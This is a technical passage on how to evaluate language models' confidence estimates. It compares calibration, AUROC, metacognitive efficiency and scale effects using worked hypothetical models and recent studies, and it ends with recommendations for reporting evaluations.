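The simplest case is a trace that the reader can check. If a model is 99% confident that 8,051 is not prime and its trace contains 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can do the multiplication. The calculation gives the reader a reason for confidence even if the model had the answer before it wrote the trace.

When the reader can't check the argument, the trace supports the model's confidence only if a worse argument would have lowered that confidence. Jia and Mu's method could test this if researchers recorded the model's confidence as well as its answer after each altered step. In the Canberra example, replacing the sentence about parliament with an irrelevant fact should lower confidence, while rephrasing the sentence should not. The test needs questions that the model can't easily answer without the trace, because on easy ones the model may stay confident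 for good reasons it never wrote down.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) notes that a model that states its confidence just after a rationale may produce the two together, without separately assessing its certainty. That confidence could still pass the test, provided it depended on the rationale's content and not its tone.

A model's confidence can be calibrated even when its written reasoning doesn't justify it. In that case, the reason to trust the confidence is the model's record on similar questions, and reading the reasoning gives no further grounds for trust.

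## How the interpretation of confidence changes its evaluation

The right comparison for scoring a model's confidence depends on what that confidence represents. If a confidence of 80% is a forecast, it should match how often answers given with that confidence are right. If it is a statistic of the answer distribution, it should match how often the model would give this answer. If it is the model's assessment of its answer, it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it is a degree of belief, it should predict what the model does next.

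### Four standards of comparison

| What confidence is taken to be | Compare it with | Metric | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast, whatever produces it | Whether the answers are right | ECE, Brier score | Users can rely on the numbers for similar questions |
| A statistic of the learned distribution | The model's own answer distribution | Average gap between stated confidence and sampling agreement | The model accurately reports how often it would give this answer |
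| An assessment of this answer | The best self-assessment the model could have made | AUROC, metacognitive efficiency | The model uses the evidence it has about its own mistakes |
| A degree of belief | The model's later choices | AUROC for answering or passing, response to stakes | The number helps to predict what the model will do |

The second standard is useful only for stated confidence, because agreement among sampled answers is itself an estimate of the model's answer distribution and so matches it trivially. None of the four standards can distinguish a model's ignorance from ambiguity in the question. That requires second-order calibration, which uses pairs of independent answers to the same question.

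### Three models and ten questions

Three hypothetical models each answer ten questions. Models A and B get seven right, and model C gets six right. Model A gives a confidence of 70% every time, model B gives 90% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, and model C gives 95% every time. When asked again, all three repeat their answers in 95% of samples, so only model C's stated confidence matches its answer distribution.

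| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.082 | 0.36 |
| Average gap from sampling agreement | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Points under a scoring rule | 1 | 7 | –2 |

The last row uses Ghosh and colleagues' scoring rule, which gives one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for a pass. Under this rule, a model should answer when its confidence is above two thirds. Model A answers everything and scores 7 − 6 = 1. Model B passes on the three questions it would get wrong and scores 7. Model C, like Model A, answers everything, but it scores −2.

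Model A has the best calibration, B the best discrimination, and C the most faithful report of its own answer distribution. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a pair much like A and B to argue that ECE can rank the wrong model higher, since of the two, only B's confidence shows which answers to trust.

The models also need different fixes. Model B already gives right and wrong answers different numbers, so replacing 90% with 100% and 50% with 0% would fix it completely. No such replacement can help model A, which gives both the same number. Model C's 95% accurately describes its output distribution, but that distribution is overconfident. Replacing 95% with 60% would make the model calibrated, but the number would no longer match how often the model gives its answer.

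### Metacognitive efficiency

One weakness of AUROC as a measure of self-assessment is that it tends to be higher on easier tasks. Someone who guesses at random is right only by luck, and no insight into their own thinking could tell them which guesses were right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, therefore recommend dividing the quality of a person's confidence by the quality their task performance would allow. Metacognition is the ability to recognise how well one's own thinking is going, and they call this ratio metacognitive efficiency.

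Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative and rates its confidence in each label. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure how well the model does the task. Say it labels 84% of the positive reviews "positive" (hits) and 16% of the negative ones (false alarms). Its sensitivity is
$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}) = 1.0 - (-1.0) = 2.0$$
where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The theory assumes that each review produces some amount of internal evidence. The amounts for positive and negative reviews form two bell curves of equal width, and $d'$ is the distance between their centres.
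2. Work out how good the confidence ratings could be. An ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence lies from the threshold between the two labels. With a $d'$ of 2.0 and a fine enough scale, this gives an AUROC of about 0.80.
3. Find the $d'$ at which an ideal observer would have produced the model's actual ratings. This is called meta-$d'$. If the ratings separate right from wrong labels with an AUROC of only 0.72, meta-$d'$ is about 1.4.
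4. Divide meta-$d'$ by $d'$. The efficiency is 1.4/2.0, or 0.7, which means that 30% of the evidence behind the labels was lost when the model rated its confidence.

An AUROC of 0.72 could also come from a weaker model with a $d'$ of 1.4 and an efficiency of 1. That model would be worse at labelling reviews, but its confidence would use all the information it had for labelling them.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the method to three models on three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, for at least 10,000 sentences per task. The table gives efficiency, with AUROC in brackets.

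| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.85) |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.63) | 0.77 (0.67) |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.69 (0.55) |

GPT-5's efficiency barely changed between tasks, although its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower efficiency. AUROC is more useful for filtering out wrong answers, because it shows how well the filter would work, while efficiency is a better guide to how well a model assesses itself.

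All nine efficiencies were below 1. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot study of one medical model, suggests a similar shortfall. The model's confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones, but apparently less well than its diagnostic performance would have allowed.

A model could have high efficiency without having reasoned about its answer. On a first-order account, confidence is a readout of the evidence that produced the answer, and a perfect readout would score exactly 1. A score reliably above 1 would be stronger evidence of reasoning, because the confidence would then contain information that the model had not used to choose its answer. A score below 1 has several possible causes, and Fleming and Lau point out that the method can't distinguish noise in the evidence behind a rating from shifts in how much evidence a high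 rating requires.

### Where the measure breaks down

Most questions that people ask language models don't have two fixed answers. Cacioli argues that meta-$d'$ is then undefined, because there is no two-way decision from which to compute $d'$. An earlier version of his paper got round this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two states to tell apart and confidence as the evidence. But $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which pushes their ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. The current version replaces the ratio with

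$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

which is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that its confidence removes. Model B would score 1 on this measure, and models A and C would score 0.

Cacioli measured this share for token probability in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On trivia, it ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the Llama 3 base model. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Gemma's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points and the Llama model's by 26.3, so differences in the measure matter in practice. However, its denominator depends only on the model's accuracy, not on how much evidence the model had about its mistakes. The measure is therefore closer to discrimination than to efficiency in Fleming and Lau's sense, and it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC.

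The original ratio is also unstable when $d'$ is small. With a meta-$d'$ of 0.5, a $d'$ of 0.4 gives an efficiency of 1.25 and a $d'$ of 0.6 gives 0.83. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran one Llama model on the same 3,000 questions with its parameters stored at two levels of numerical precision. From the lower precision to the higher, its efficiency rose from 0.61 to 1.54 on arts questions and fell from 1.21 to 0.80 on geography questions. The order of the four subjects by AUROC did not change. Every $d'$ was below 0.9. The questions were also open-ended, so the study used the calculation that Cacioli rejected three months later. The results are therefore better evidence of a problem with the ratio than of a change in the model, and the efficiency of 1.54 is not evidence of a second-order evaluation.

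Even on suitable tasks, the efficiency ratio doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on people who had made two-way choices. The ratio fell slightly as the task became easier and rose somewhat when people gave higher confidence ratings overall. AUROC depended on difficulty far more strongly, so the ratio is still the better choice for comparing tasks of unequal difficulty.

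### The effect of the confidence scale

The scale on which a model states its confidence can change its score. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on several scales. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78 to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2's reported efficiency was 0.92 on this scale, 0.95 on the 0 to 20 scale and 0.69 on the 60 to 100 scale. Every model did best on the 0 to 20 scale, with gains of 0.03 to 0.07 over the usual one.

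Part of the drop on the narrow scale may come from the calculation. Dai and Wang convert every scale to a range from 0 to 1 and, in one of two versions, count values above 0.9 as high confidence. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often. This converts to 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 100, which counts as high, but to (95 – 60)/40, or 0.875, on the scale from 60 to 100, which doesn't. A model that kept writing 95 on both scales would therefore get different scores for the same replies. Dai and Wang also derive $d'$ from confidence and correctness, so Cacioli's objection applies to their ratios. Their results show that scores from different scales aren't comparable, but not how much the scale affects a model's assessment of its answers.

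### Confidence and later choices

If confidence is a degree of belief, a model should weigh it against the stakes when choosing an answer. Servajean and Servajean tested whether stakes affect decisions by warning the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5 became much more reluctant to give the risky answer. The amount of evidence it required shifted by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations depending on which answer the warning was about, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 for the other two models. The models did not state their confidence in this experiment, so it shows that their decisions responded to risk, but not that stated confidence played any part.

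Kumaran and colleagues came closer to testing the link in their experiments on abstention. They told four models how confident they had to be to answer. The models used their confidence to apply this threshold, but weighted confidence and the threshold differently. Against a benchmark of 1, the values ranged from 0.66 to 1.80, and only DeepSeek, at 1.05, was close.

A good score by this standard helps someone who has to predict an automated agent's behaviour. It does not guarantee accuracy, because stated confidence can predict a model's commitment to an answer better than it predicts correctness.

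### Whether users need more than reliable numbers

Servajean and Servajean argue that, for managing risk, only outcomes matter, such as whether a language model's confidence predicts correct answers. They leave open whether models monitor themselves or imitate people who do. People similarly rely on weather forecasts because of their record, though few know how a forecaster arrives at a 70% chance of rain.

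Users will notice a difference in how models produce their confidence only if it affects the results, and tests of the results can find any difference that does. Nobody therefore has to settle what confidence is in order to evaluate it. Standards based on an interpretation can even mislead. For example, model C meets one of them perfectly but loses points on every set of questions like these.

If the questions stay similar, a good calibration record is enough to evaluate a model's confidence. But the record covers only the conditions in which it was collected, and nobody can test every condition in advance. An interpretation of the confidence helps predict which changes will make the record unreliable.

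Imagine two models that both score exactly like model B on ten arithmetic problems. Seven problems are short, and both models get them right. Three are long, and both get them wrong. One model states 50% whenever a problem is long. The other checks each answer by working backwards and states 50% when the check fails. No score on these ten problems can separate them. Now give both models ten short problems, four of which contain a trap that catches them both:

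| Source of the confidence | Stated confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the problem | 90% for every answer | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Checking the answer | 90% when right, 50% when wrong | 1 | 0.11 |

If further training taught both models to solve long problems, the first model's stated confidence on those problems would stay at 50% even though its answers were now right. Someone who knew where its confidence came from could have predicted both failures.

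### New subjects, further training and changed prompts

Confidence based on a general sense of difficulty should match performance on questions that every model finds easy or impossible, and fail where one model's strengths differ from those of others. Moran and Whiting found this pattern in 20 models' self-assessments. Once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relation between confidence and performance collapsed. A model's self-assessment described other models' performance about as well as its own. The models could assess themselves only with a yes or no, so graded confidence might do better.

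Reliability also varies by subject. In the four models Cacioli tested, token probability was least informative on science and technology. For Gemma 2, it removed 8% of the uncertainty about correctness on science and technology, compared with 28% on popular culture. Liu and colleagues' survey reports that models are especially poor at predicting difficulty on hard or unfamiliar tasks. Confidence based on a record of question types should fail in this way, and the confidence of the model Wang and colleagues trained did so on harder mathematics.

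The distributional interpretation's most successful prediction is that further training on a different objective can undo the calibration that next-word training produced. Instruction tuning did this in the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, and a developer who knew only the base models' calibration results would have had no warning of it.

The two interpretations also differ in how confidence should respond to a changed prompt. The probability of the next token depends on all the text before it, so a different introduction can change it even if the evidence for the answer stays the same. An assessment of whether the answer is true should not change with the wording or scale. Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt greatly changed the token probability of identical answers, so a threshold set under one prompt can be useless under another.

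These findings come from separate experiments, and none of the researchers first identified how a model produces its confidence and then predicted which change would make that confidence unreliable. Such predictions will also be less clear for a model that uses several methods at once. An interpretation therefore can't replace tests of reliability, but an evaluator can use it to decide which tests to run first.

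### Choosing and reporting an evaluation

1. **Start from the use.** A clinic that sends doubtful answers to a doctor needs calibration and discrimination on its own cases. A developer who says that a model knows its limits has to show that it predicts its mistakes better than an outside observer does.
2. **Record how the confidence was obtained.** The report should give the model version, numerical precision, temperature, full prompt and confidence scale, and say whether the model wrote a reasoning trace first.
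3. **Check the answer key by hand.** Cacioli's automatic marker often rejected right answers that stood inside a longer sentence, and missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After he corrected this, the model with apparently the most informative confidence dropped to third of four.
4. **Look at the raw numbers before scoring them.** *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) describes three response styles among 20 frontier models, two of which gave no information about which answers were right. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) first rules out degenerate data, then treats the data as insufficient if any cell of the table of confidence against correctness has fewer than five entries. Models A and C never vary their confidence, so they would fail at once. Model B would need far more than ten questions.
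5. **Report accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC together**, with margins of error and separate figures for each subject. A useful baseline for the Brier score is a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy, which gives 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time.
6. **Add the measure that the interpretation calls for.** For a claim about the answer distribution, this is the gap from sampling agreement. For self-assessment, it is metacognitive efficiency if the task has two possible answers, $d'$ is well above zero and there are at least 100 trials, the minimum Rahnev recommends for comparing people. On open-ended questions, AUROC is safer, provided the models or tasks being compared have similar accuracy.
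7. **Change one condition at a time and repeat the test.** Some changes should leave confidence alone, such as a new wording or scale. Others should move it, such as a planted error in the answer. The report should include the changes under which the confidence stopped being reliable, because users need to know when to collect a new record.
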